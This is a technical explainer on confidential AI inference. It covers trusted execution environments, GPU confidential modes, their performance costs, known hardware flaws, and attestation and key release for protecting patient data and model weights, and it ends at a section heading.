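# Confidential and Certified AI Inference with Compartmentalised Enclaves

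## The parties to an inference and what each wants kept secret

Inference is the use of a trained AI model to compute output text from input text. Confidential inference prevents whoever operates the machines from reading the user's data or the model. Certified inference adds evidence about the run that an outsider can check.

Suppose a hospital wants short summaries of its patient notes. The company that owns its preferred model keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, secret. That company runs the model on machines rented from a cloud provider. Every note therefore leaves the hospital and is processed, along with the secret weights, on hardware that neither the hospital nor the model company owns.

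*Confidential Inference Systems* (June 2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the model developer Anthropic, uses the usual names for the parties. The hospital is the data owner. It has to protect both the notes and the summaries, since a summary of a psychiatric history is about as sensitive as the history itself. It wants to keep them from the cloud provider's staff, from anyone who has broken into the provider's systems, and from the model company, which has no need to see them.

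The company is the model owner, and it wants to keep the model's weights and architecture (the order and layout of the mathematical operations) secret. The cloud provider could copy both because it holds the disks. The hospital could also copy them if the company installed the model on the hospital's own servers. An organisation that adapts someone else's model with its own private data may also own the resulting model.

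The cloud provider is the service provider. It may rent out bare machines or sell inference directly, as Amazon does with Bedrock. It wants to be able to tell its customers truthfully that it cannot see their secrets. The scheme treats it as having no secret of its own, which is a slight simplification. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that know-how about running large models at scale also passes between a model company and its cloud partner, and that companies worry about giving it away.

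Each party treats the other two as possible adversaries. Even a trustworthy cloud company counts as one, because an intruder with administrator rights or a bribed employee has the same powers over a machine as the company that owns it. A design that protects against the company should therefore protect against them too.

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank priorities for AI security. Confidential computing, the hardware technique behind most confidential inference, came fourth in importance. The researchers report demand for it from customers in regulated industries, who want assurance that the AI provider's own staff cannot reach their data, and from model companies, which want to run secret weights on hardware they do not control. The ranking deserves some caution because three of the authors work for Irregular, which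 sells security assessments to AI companies. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the other authors, put the paper through independent review.

### What ordinary encryption leaves exposed

The hospital already encrypts its notes on disk and again when it sends them over the network. Security engineers call these two states data at rest and data in transit, and they have good, cheap tools for protecting both. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) describes the third state, data in use, as the new frontier.

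An ordinary processor cannot do useful arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. A language model turns a note into a list of numbers and multiplies them by its weights in each layer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that these operations need direct access to the values of both the notes and the weights. During computation, both are therefore decrypted in the memory of a rented machine, where the software controlling the machine can copy or change them. *Confidential computing*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), mentions the dangers of unauthorised reading and modification. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre's *Confidential computing* (2025) describes secure processing as the remaining challenge, especially where a cloud provider manages both the code and the environment in which it runs.

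Confidential computing closes the gap with hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose memory the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. The hardware disables debugging tools inside the area, because a breakpoint or a memory trace would otherwise expose its contents. It can also sign a statement of which code it has loaded, a procedure called remote attestation.

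An enclave is one isolated instance of a TEE. Early enclaves held a single program. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), one of the first such products, offered little memory and required software written specifically for it. Most developers of large-model services would find these limits unworkable. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is an enclave that holds a complete virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software runs in it with little or no change. Arm calls its version a realm. Cohere, an AI company, runs its own models in CVMs. Its documentation, *Confidential Computing Primer*, describes how the processor encrypts all of the virtual machine's memory so that the cloud operator cannot read it, while the application inside runs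 normally.

The host is the untrusted software on the machine outside the enclave, most importantly the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. The host starts enclaves and gives them memory and processor time. It can always withhold these resources or shut an enclave down, so the technology does not guarantee that the hospital will receive its summaries.

The last basic term is the trusted computing base (TCB), all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a stated guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on a component, whether or not the component is reliable, so a buggy driver belongs to the TCB if a bug in it can leak the notes. For the hospital, the TCB would include the processor and its firmware, the graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic, and every piece of software in the enclave that handles decrypted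 text. A CVM moves an entire operating system inside the boundary, which spares the developers a rewrite but gives an attacker much more code to probe.

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes in its technical position paper that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure an entire system. It notes that developers must harden their workloads against attacks from the host, that mature software for tying decryption keys to attestation is lacking, and that ensuring the integrity of the whole TCB takes deep expertise.

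### Confidentiality, integrity and evidence

People often use "secure" for three different properties of an inference. Confidentiality means that nobody unauthorised reads the notes or the weights. Integrity means that the computation is the one the parties agreed on, with the right code and weights and an unaltered note. Evidence lets someone who was not there check a claim about the run. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from the Hazy Research group at Stanford, similarly lists confidentiality, integrity and authenticity as the core guarantees of a TEE.

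An inference can be confidential without having integrity, and the reverse. If the model company runs short of graphics chips and loads a smaller model into the enclave, every note stays secret, but the hospital gets summaries from a model it did not choose. If an honest provider runs the right model on an ordinary server, the computation has integrity, but the hospital cannot verify that, and the provider's engineers could have read every note and summary.

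The value of evidence also depends on who has to rely on it. A log that satisfies the model company's own auditors may be worthless to a hospital that suspects the company. In what follows, a certificate is evidence that someone else can use to check a stated claim about an inference. What the certificate claims matters as much as the checking. For example, a certificate that a particular model produced a summary doesn't show whether the summary left out the patient's penicillin allergy.

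### Confidential data and confidential models

Pattern Labs and Anthropic split the design problem into two aspects, which a system may implement separately or together. The confidential data aspect keeps the user's inputs and outputs secret. The two organisations compare this to an end-to-end encrypted channel with the model at the far end. The protection must also cover any data the service fetches while handling a request, such as older database records or cached text.

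To keep patients' notes confidential from the provider, the hospital has to encrypt them so that only the enclave can decrypt them. If the hospital's encrypted connection ends at the provider's front-end server, which then forwards the notes to an enclave, the provider can read them before they reach the enclave. The enclave may still protect the weights, but even a flawless one can't keep the notes confidential in this setup.

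The confidential model aspect keeps the weights and architecture secret. The model company stores them encrypted and releases the key only to an enclave that has proved what code it is running. This lets the company place its model in a rented data centre, at the edge of a network for speed, or on the hospital's own premises. The program inside the enclave, a generic loader that decrypts and runs a model, is deliberately not secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit its source, because a program that can decrypt everyone's secrets can also leak them. Auditing the source is not enough if the model company alone compiles the program, because the hospital then cannot be sure that the running version matches the source it read.

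Developers of the most dangerous models may want to keep the weights secret even from their own staff. A 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels, the top two of which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise the report as saying that models at those levels should have protection against physical attack and encryption keys that the TEE itself generates and stores. They add that a company with such models may want to block its staff's access to the weights from the start of training.

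Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that a model owner be able to confirm which program is handling its weights and where the weights travel. For the data owner, they make the equivalent check optional. They acknowledge that without it the data may well stay confidential, but the data owner has to trust the model owner explicitly. A hospital should probably treat the check as compulsory, because otherwise it is protected from the cloud provider but the model company may still be able to access its data.

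### Where such a system can fail

The paper assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the host, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. It groups the remaining threats by source.

Systemic risks lie in components that the builder of a service buys and has to rely on. A processor may have a flaw that lets a neighbouring program infer secrets from the behaviour of a shared cache. Someone with physical access may read the memory chips directly. Someone who steals the key that signs attestations can forge them to make a malicious enclave look genuine. The builder can do little about these risks beyond installing patches promptly, although for models at the highest of the RAND levels the recommendation is to employ a team to look for unknown flaws in these components.

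Introduced risks come from the builder's own design, code and settings. If a developer leaves the enclave in debug mode, its memory is open to inspection. A bug in the code that parses incoming text can let an attacker run commands inside the enclave. If the company retires a faulty enclave but forgets to cancel its right to fetch keys, an attacker can run the old version and exploit the known fault.

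In one of the paper's scenarios, an intruder obtains the model weights without attacking the hardware. The model company keeps its decryption key in the cloud provider's key management service, with a policy that lets only the enclave use it. The intruder takes over the company's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy to give himself access to the key, and decrypts them. The cloud provider could do much the same, since it runs the key service. Design reviews and penetration tests can catch mistakes of this kind, so it is useful to distinguish them from hardware attacks.

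The line between the two classes is blurry. Pattern Labs and Anthropic classify a key service that fails to check attestation signatures as a systemic risk, yet if the model company wrote that service, the mistake is its own. They also say that some systemic risks may fall outside the threat model. An engineer deciding what to work on can reasonably exclude those risks, but that does not help a hospital whose notes have leaked through a processor flaw.

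### Why not compute on encrypted data?

All of this leaves the hospital depending on a chip maker. Cryptographers have two ways to avoid that, and both produce correct or nearly correct answers from real language models.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers while they remain encrypted. The hospital would send encrypted notes, the server would return an encrypted summary, and only the hospital could decrypt it. However, an encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server must refresh it, a compute-intensive step called bootstrapping. Secure multiparty computation instead splits the data into random-looking shares and gives them to separate parties, who compute together by exchanging messages. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cachemir* that these schemes either move a great deal of data or need a third party that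 promises not to collude. In the second case, the hospital would be trusting a promise between companies instead of a chip.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic dismissed homomorphic encryption in a footnote as too immature for the scale of AI inference. Researchers have since made it much faster, but it is still too immature for large models. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) with Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics chip, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Neither figure includes writing an answer. Yu and colleagues report just under 100 seconds for each token the same model writes, so a 200-token summary could take about five and a half hours, even though the model is small by current standards.

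Even then the hospital would have to stay online to help choose each token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that keeps the whole decoding loop on the server. On GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with around 124 million parameters, the system took 4,630 seconds to read the prompt and then 544 seconds for each token. Most of the time per token went to 1,072 bootstraps, at about 0.37 seconds each.

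*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 cryptographic systems of both kinds and their hybrids. The largest model run under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. For a model of 70 billion, the paper projects between two minutes and several hours per token, against tens of milliseconds without encryption. The two-minute figure makes its method look better than it is, because it leaves out roughly 1.4 terabytes of key material that somebody must prepare and deliver for each query. The projections extrapolate from papers that measured different things under different assumptions, so the ranking of methods is loose. But the projected slowdown is a thousand to a hundred thousand times, which would still be large even if the estimates were well off.

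People usually object to the cryptographic systems' overhead, but these systems also suit the hospital's case less well than they first appear to. In the designs of Yu and colleagues and of Kanpak and Unat, the server holds the weights unencrypted. This is fine when the model company owns the server, but on a rented server it exposes the weights to the cloud provider. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 are designed for a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn private data. They offer no assurance that the summary came from the right computation if the server cheats.

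Hardware protection slows inference far less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that H100 chips lost 4 to 8 per cent of their throughput in confidential mode, and that the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. Enclaves on ordinary processors lost under 10 per cent when running Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. On Nvidia's newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1 to 3 per cent with careful configuration. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, but they also report that standard inference software lost 30 to 40 per cent at its default settings.

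## How processors and GPUs isolate a computation

The hospital's note reaches the rented machine as an encrypted network packet. The cloud provider's hypervisor can see the packet's length, arrival time and sender, but only the CVM has the key to decrypt it. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a CVM has its own protected memory and can also share some memory with the hypervisor for input and output. The hypervisor puts the packet in the shared memory, and software inside the CVM copies it into protected memory and decrypts it there. From then on, the note's secrecy depends on the hardware.

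### From small enclaves to whole virtual machines

Intel's SGX protects only the part of a program inside an enclave, leaving the rest of the program and the operating system outside. Whenever the protected part needs something from the operating system, such as the contents of a file, the processor must save the enclave's state, clear its caches and leave the enclave. Moving data between the enclave's small reserved memory and ordinary memory also requires verification.

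Library operating systems such as Gramine, thin layers that handle a program's system requests, later spared developers most of the work of rewriting programs for SGX. *Confidential LLM Inference* compares Gramine on SGX with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine. Running Llama 2 on one processor, SGX had an overhead of 4.8 to 6.2 per cent and TDX one of 5.5 to 10.7 per cent. TDX's overhead was slightly higher because it includes the ordinary overhead of running a virtual machine. On two processors, SGX's overhead rose as high as 230 per cent, mainly because SGX presented the memory of both processors as a single pool and could place all the data beside one of them. TDX's overhead stayed between 12 and 24 per cent, and the experimenters found TDX much easier to work with.

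AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP, and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Cloud providers already rent out machines with TDX or SEV-SNP.

The larger TCB of a CVM also includes anyone who can log in to its operating system. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk that a hospital could easily overlook. Many clouds manage their virtual machines with Kubernetes, a system for deploying and supervising software. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command line with full rights inside a CVM and read its data. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the CVM's own software allows the administrator's access. The paper proposes releasing decryption keys only to the application, after attestation, and disabling memory dumps in the CVM's operating system.

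### Why encrypting memory was not enough

*Lost in the Pages* (2025) lists the stages in which AMD built its protection. In 2016, AMD added an engine to its server chips to encrypt data on its way to main memory. Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) used this engine to protect virtual machines from the hypervisor. But when a virtual machine paused, the hypervisor could still read the processor's registers, which hold the values in current use. SEV-ES, released in 2017, encrypts the registers as well.

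This still left the integrity of memory unprotected. The hypervisor maps each address a virtual machine uses to a physical page of memory. A malicious hypervisor could restore an old copy of a page without breaking any encryption, and the virtual machine would decrypt the stale data and carry on. If the page listed the staff allowed to read patient notes, an employee the hospital removed yesterday would be on the list again.

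SEV-SNP prevents this with a Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of every physical page and the one address at which a virtual machine may use it. Under the rules described in *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), only a page's owner can write to it, and a hypervisor that reads a CVM's page gets ciphertext. The CVM must also explicitly accept each page before using it, and accessing an unaccepted page raises an exception. According to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), the hardware also rejects any change in a page's status that breaks the permitted order. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that newer AMD server processors can hide the ciphertext too. A host that can watch ciphertext can tell when the underlying value changes.

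TDX works on similar lines. The hypervisor never holds the keys to the CVM's memory, and the hardware detects corrupted or remapped pages.

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the hospital no longer has to trust the cloud provider's software, but it must still trust AMD's manufacturing, key handling and security-processor firmware, as well as the cryptography. It must also assume that whoever holds the machine will not mount invasive physical attacks.

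### An owner for every block of memory

Arm's design, CCA, is the easiest to follow step by step because Arm put most of the mechanism in firmware. It is also the newest, so Abdollahi and colleagues had to work on prototypes. They expect CCA to reach both cloud servers and edge devices such as smartphones.

A processor with CCA is always in one of four states, called worlds. The hypervisor and ordinary virtual machines run in the normal world. The secure world usually holds the device vendor's services. Realms, Arm's CVMs, run in the realm world. The root world is reserved for the Monitor, the most privileged firmware, which starts the other components and switches the processor between worlds.

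The hardware divides physical memory into 4 KB blocks called granules, and a table records which world each granule belongs to. When software tries to access a granule, the hardware compares the granule's world with the processor's current world and allows or blocks the access according to fixed rules.

| Processor is in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
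| Normal world | allowed | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Secure world | allowed | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Realm world | allowed | blocked | allowed | blocked |
| Root world | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The hypervisor runs in the normal world, so it cannot access a granule that contains the decrypted note. A realm can read normal memory, which is how it collects the hospital's packet.

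The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), a small piece of firmware in the realm world, checks the hypervisor's requests about a realm's memory and processor time. Suppose the summarising service needs more memory for a long note. The hypervisor first gives up a granule, whose tag changes from normal to realm, and can no longer read it. The hypervisor then requests that the RMM place the granule at a given address in the hospital's realm. The RMM checks that the granule belongs to the realm world and that no other realm is using it. If so, it adds the granule to the realm's translation table, which maps the realm's addresses to physical ones, and the service can start writing to it. The RMM keeps this table and the realm's saved registers in separate granules, where the hypervisor cannot change them.

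Abdollahi and colleagues point out that the hardware check separates realms from the host but not from one another, because all realms carry the same tag. If the hospital's realm shares a machine with a stranger's, only the RMM's checks keep the two apart. AMD and Intel put more of this work into hardware and microcode, the low-level program inside a processor. Arm's approach makes it easier to add features or fix mistakes by updating the firmware, but a bug in the RMM could expose one customer's notes to another. The RMM's code is therefore an obvious candidate for formal proof.

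### Across the link to the GPU

A small model can run without a graphics processing unit (GPU). *Confidential LLM Inference* found that, for Llama 2 7B with small batches, confidential GPUs cost up to twice as much as TDX processors for the same number of tokens. The costs were equal at a batch size of 128. Larger models and busier services need GPUs, so the note has to leave the processor.

The note travels over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. On an ordinary server, the GPU fetches the data from main memory. Neither devices nor the hypervisor can access a CVM's protected memory, so NVIDIA's confidential mode transfers data through a bounce buffer in shared memory. At start-up, the GPU and the CVM agree on a secret key. The GPU driver, which runs inside the CVM, encrypts the note with AES-GCM, a cipher that also reveals tampering. The driver puts the ciphertext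 in the buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Someone who controls the host or has tapped the link sees only the ciphertext, its size and its timing. The driver encrypts its commands to the GPU in the same way.

The note and the weights must be readable inside the GPU for it to compute on them. The GPU keeps the host out by blocking access to its memory over PCIe. The H100 does not encrypt this memory, so its secrecy depends on that barrier and on the difficulty of probing memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor. It is less clear whether the newer Blackwell generation encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that it does but did not test this. Asad and Grunseid make the same claim in their introduction, but their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts includes the connections and omits the memory. They took the security guarantees as given and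 measured only speed.

The ban on debugging tools inside a TEE also applies to the GPU. NVIDIA's profiler cannot trace what runs there in confidential mode, which also restricts fine-grained timers because an attacker could infer secrets from them. Some inference software uses those timers to choose the fastest version of each operation, so it may choose a slow one when the timings are unreliable.

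The summary returns by the same route. The GPU encrypts each token and writes it to a bounce buffer, the driver decrypts it inside the CVM, and the service encrypts the text again before sending it to the hospital.

Outsiders have to trust NVIDIA's account for much of this. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out what they could about the mode from the outside, and describe it as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. They tested whether data stayed protected on the various paths between processor and GPU, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

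### Several GPUs, and whole racks

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so it is split across several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. These results are computed from the note and may reveal parts of it. H100-generation GPUs do not encrypt NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for these machines assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single CVM. No other customer shares the connection, but anyone who physically tapped it could read the data. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink in groups of up to eight. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced bandwidth for bulk copies between four B200s by about 11 per cent and made very small transfers about four times slower.

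The bounce buffer is meant to be temporary. Under a newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a CVM can admit a device to its trust boundary and let it read protected memory directly over a hardware-encrypted link. Intel's support for TDISP is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. The GPU has to support TDISP too, and Schambach and colleagues report that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs did not yet do so. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not shipping for their B200 system. Until that support ships, confidential GPUs also can't exchange data directly with a network card, so services that read prompts on one machine and write the answers on another have to send everything through the processors in between.

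NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 contains 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. The company presented it in January 2026 and promised availability through partners from the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* (2026). NVIDIA now lists the platform's chips as in full production. These product descriptions carry less weight than outsiders' measurements of the H100 and B200.

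### What the protection costs

NVIDIA advertises confidential inference at up to 98 per cent of normal speed. In its own tests of Qwen3.5-397B on a server with B300 chips, throughput fell by between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent. Others have measured much larger losses.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a part of Mozilla, tested two models on a machine rented from Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They report throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, calculated relative to the slower, confidential run. Relative to the ordinary run, the baseline used for the other figures here, the losses are about 15 and 17.5 per cent. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested one H100 on a harder job that required repeated swapping between three models. Throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher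 without confidential mode, which means that confidential mode reduced it by 31 to 41 per cent.

| Measured by | GPU | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), 32 requests at once, tuned | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 × B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once, untuned | 34–39% |
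| *Confidential LLM Inference* | 1 × H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 × H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | about 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 × H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | about 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 × H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, batch size 1 | 62.8% overhead |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 × H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, batch size 64 | 35.0% overhead |
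| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 × H100 | Three models of 7B to 8B, swapped in and out | 31–41% |

Schambach and colleagues do not make clear which run their percentages start from, so the true losses may be smaller than their rows suggest.

Most of the spread comes from how the software divides up the work. A GPU runs short programs called kernels, which the processor has to submit. Asad and Grunseid timed one submission at 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, where the command goes through an encrypted channel. The extra 12 microseconds matters little for a long job, but it adds up over many submissions. vLLM, a widely used inference program, made about 185 submissions for each step of generating text with Qwen3.5-9B. That added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third at a batch size of 8. The added time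 is the same however many requests share the step, so a larger batch reduces the added time per request. Engineers can also record a sequence of kernels and submit it as one unit, which in a synthetic test cut the time for a confidential step from 2.41 to 1.04 times the ordinary figure.

Waiting accounts for another large part of the loss. After each step, the processor copies the new token back from the GPU. Inference software normally does this while the GPU works on the next token, but in confidential mode the copy blocks other work until it finishes. With Qwen3-8B and 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57 per cent of the time, down from 74 per cent. Moving the copy to a separate worker reduced the loss on one GPU to below 1 per cent in most tests with a 72-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA's benchmark included the same change, which probably explains much of the difference between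 its results and those of Schambach and colleagues.

It does not explain why *Confidential LLM Inference*, which also used vLLM without these repairs, found only small losses on an H100. The processors, GPUs and software versions all differed from those of Asad and Grunseid, and neither set of results shows which difference mattered. Wang and colleagues did no detailed profiling, so the source of their losses is also unknown.

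With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic reduces performance, even with larger batches. In NVIDIA's tests with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, the loss grew from 2.0 per cent with 4 simultaneous requests to 7.5 per cent with 128. Asad and Grunseid found that most of the loss comes from reading the prompt, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data at once. Writing the answer adds little, so the percentage loss is smaller for long answers. On eight B200s with 1,024-token prompts, they measured a loss of 14.4 per cent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 per cent for answers of 2,048. A hospital that wants short summaries of long notes would be closer to the higher figure.

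Swapping models is slow in confidential mode because all the weights have to cross the encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid measured ordinary transfers to a B200 at 51.6 gigabytes a second and confidential ones at 3.5, although another of their tests reached about 10. At 51.6 and 3.5 gigabytes a second, the 16 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 0.3 and 4.6 seconds to transfer. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues found that a loaded model processed requests equally fast in both modes. With a 40-second deadline, though, the system answered about 50 per cent of requests in time in confidential mode and 70 per cent in ordinary mode. With an 80-second deadline, it answered more than 90 per cent in either mode. A provider can avoid most of this slowdown by giving each model its own GPU, but that is expensive if some of the models are rarely used.

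Average losses can also understate the delays users notice. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 in ordinary mode. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode, because only the confidential server had reached its limit. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity as a starting point.

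### Where the isolation has failed

In January 2026 five researchers published StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors from the first Zen generation to the fifth. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* traces the flaw to an undocumented configuration bit that the processor failed to stop the hypervisor from setting. A malicious hypervisor could use the bit to corrupt the stack pointer of a CVM running on the other half of the same processor core. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps its working values and the place it should return to after each subroutine, so an attacker who shifts it can change what the program does next. The researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), say this is enough to run code inside the CVM and gain higher privileges there.

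The attack breaks the CVM's integrity rather than decrypting its memory from outside. Confidentiality is then lost too, because code running inside the CVM can read whatever the CVM can read. The researchers described stolen keys and passwords, and the hospital's notes would be equally exposed. AMD rated the flaw as low in severity, and its score was 4.6 out of 10. SecurityWeek reports that patches for the affected server processors had been available since July 2025. Such ratings usually drop when an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, but confidential computing exists to protect against attackers who have those rights. A hospital should therefore take StackWarp more seriously than its score would normally warrant.

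Five Google researchers reported an earlier flaw that affected SEV, SEV-ES and SEV-SNP. AMD (2025) rated its severity 7.2 (high) and issued firmware updates. Several updates for embedded processors date from December 2024, and AMD planned another for May 2025. It added its Zen 5 chips to the list of affected products only in April 2025. A third flaw, under embargo until May 2026, threatens attestation evidence because it let attackers use software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of one AMD processor generation.

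The cloud provider installs these patches. A hospital that treats the provider as a possible adversary can't rely on the provider's assurance that a server is up to date, so it has to check the firmware version in the report that the hardware signs.

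## What the hardware signs, and how keys are released

The hospital would find the firmware version in an attestation report, a short record that the processor fills in and signs. Before sending a note, the hospital's software requests this report and compares it with the expected values. The model company makes nearly the same check before it releases the key to its weights.

### One exchange, step by step

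The process begins when the host launches the CVM. As the host loads the virtual machine's initial contents into protected memory, the hardware hashes them one block at a time, combining each result with the next block:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, xᵢ is the i-th block, and ‖ joins two bit strings end to end. The last value is the measurement. Changing any bit of a block, or the order of the blocks, changes the measurement, and nobody knows a practical way to find other contents that give the same one.

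Later, the hospital's software connects and sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. Software inside the CVM generates a new key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory, and hashes the challenge with the public key. It passes the hash to the processor, which copies it into the report. The processor adds the measurement, its own firmware version and the launch settings, none of which the software in the CVM can alter. It then signs the report with an attestation key that nobody outside the hardware should hold.

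The CVM replies with the report, the public key and a chain of certificates. The hospital already has the manufacturer's root key. The manufacturer used that key to sign an intermediate key, and the intermediate key to sign a certificate for this processor. The hospital's software verifies each signature and checks that the manufacturer has not revoked any of the certificates. It then recomputes the hash of its challenge and the public key, compares it with the hash in the report, and compares the report's other fields with the values it expects. If everything matches, it uses the public key to agree on a session key with the CVM and encrypts the note with the session key.

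With invented values, a simplified report for the summarising service might look like this:

| Field | Value | What it proves if the signature is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge and key | hash of 7c41…e9 and the CVM's public key | The report is newer than the hospital's challenge, and the public key came from this CVM |
| Launch measurement | a93f…02 | The CVM started with the contents of release 4.2 of the summarising service |
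| Debug mode | off | The host cannot use the processor's debugging functions to read the CVM |
| Firmware version | 31 | The processor's firmware is new enough to include the StackWarp patch |
| Chip identifier | 5be0…77 | Which processor produced the report |
| Signature | 3d19…c4 | Whoever signed the fields above had that processor's attestation key |

Without the challenge, the host could replace the software and replay a report made before the change. Without the hash of the enclave's public key in the report, a malicious host could pass the hospital's challenge to a genuine enclave and return the enclave's report with the host's own public key. The hospital would then encrypt its notes with the host's key, and the host could read them. Because the report contains the hash, the hospital's software detects that the substituted key doesn't match and stops.

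The hospital can have another party check the evidence. The Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023 and many products follow, separates the party that checks the evidence from the party that acts on the result. The checker then becomes part of the hospital's TCB, so if the cloud provider runs the checking service, the hospital must again trust the provider.

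### From a valid report to a decryption key

For the model company, the exchange ends with the release of a key. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the company encrypts its weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves a key management service (KMS). Ordinary cloud storage can hold both the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key. The enclave fetches them, opens an encrypted connection to the KMS through the host, and sends the encrypted data key with an attestation report that contains a new public key. The KMS checks the report, decrypts the data key, and re-encrypts it to the enclave's public key. The host carries this traffic but cannot read the data key.

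The existing ways cloud services hand secrets to programs rely on software that confidential computing treats as untrusted. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the usual arrangement in Kubernetes, where a program presents an identity to a secrets broker, which trusts the cluster's control software. A cloud provider that runs the control software could give that identity to its own program.

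Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, and some of these services can already check attestation reports, but anyone who can edit its access policy can get the weights. If the model company runs the KMS on its own machine, the provider can no longer get the weights this way, but the company has to write the code that checks reports, and a mistake in it could release the key to a malicious enclave. A KMS inside the TEE keeps the key there from the moment it is created. In enclaves without persistent storage, the KMS would have to stay running and hold the key in encrypted memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the KMS to log every use of the key, wherever it runs. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

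A key can also depend on the measurements directly. Ferro, Sisinni and colleagues (2026), in *DICE-anchored Realms on Arm CCA*, propose adding such a scheme, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), to Arm's realms. It starts from a secret built into the chip and derives a new secret for each layer of software:

CDIₙ = F(CDIₙ₋₁ ‖ TCIₙ)

TCIₙ is the measurement of layer n, CDIₙ is the secret that layer receives, and F is a one-way function. If someone replaces the firmware, every later secret changes, so the realm on top can no longer derive its old keys. A remote party that sees the realm use the right key can infer that the right software is running beneath it, without requesting a new report for every decision. An ordinary security update also changes the keys, so the model company would have to prepare its encrypted weights again for each new version.

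### Adding the GPU's report

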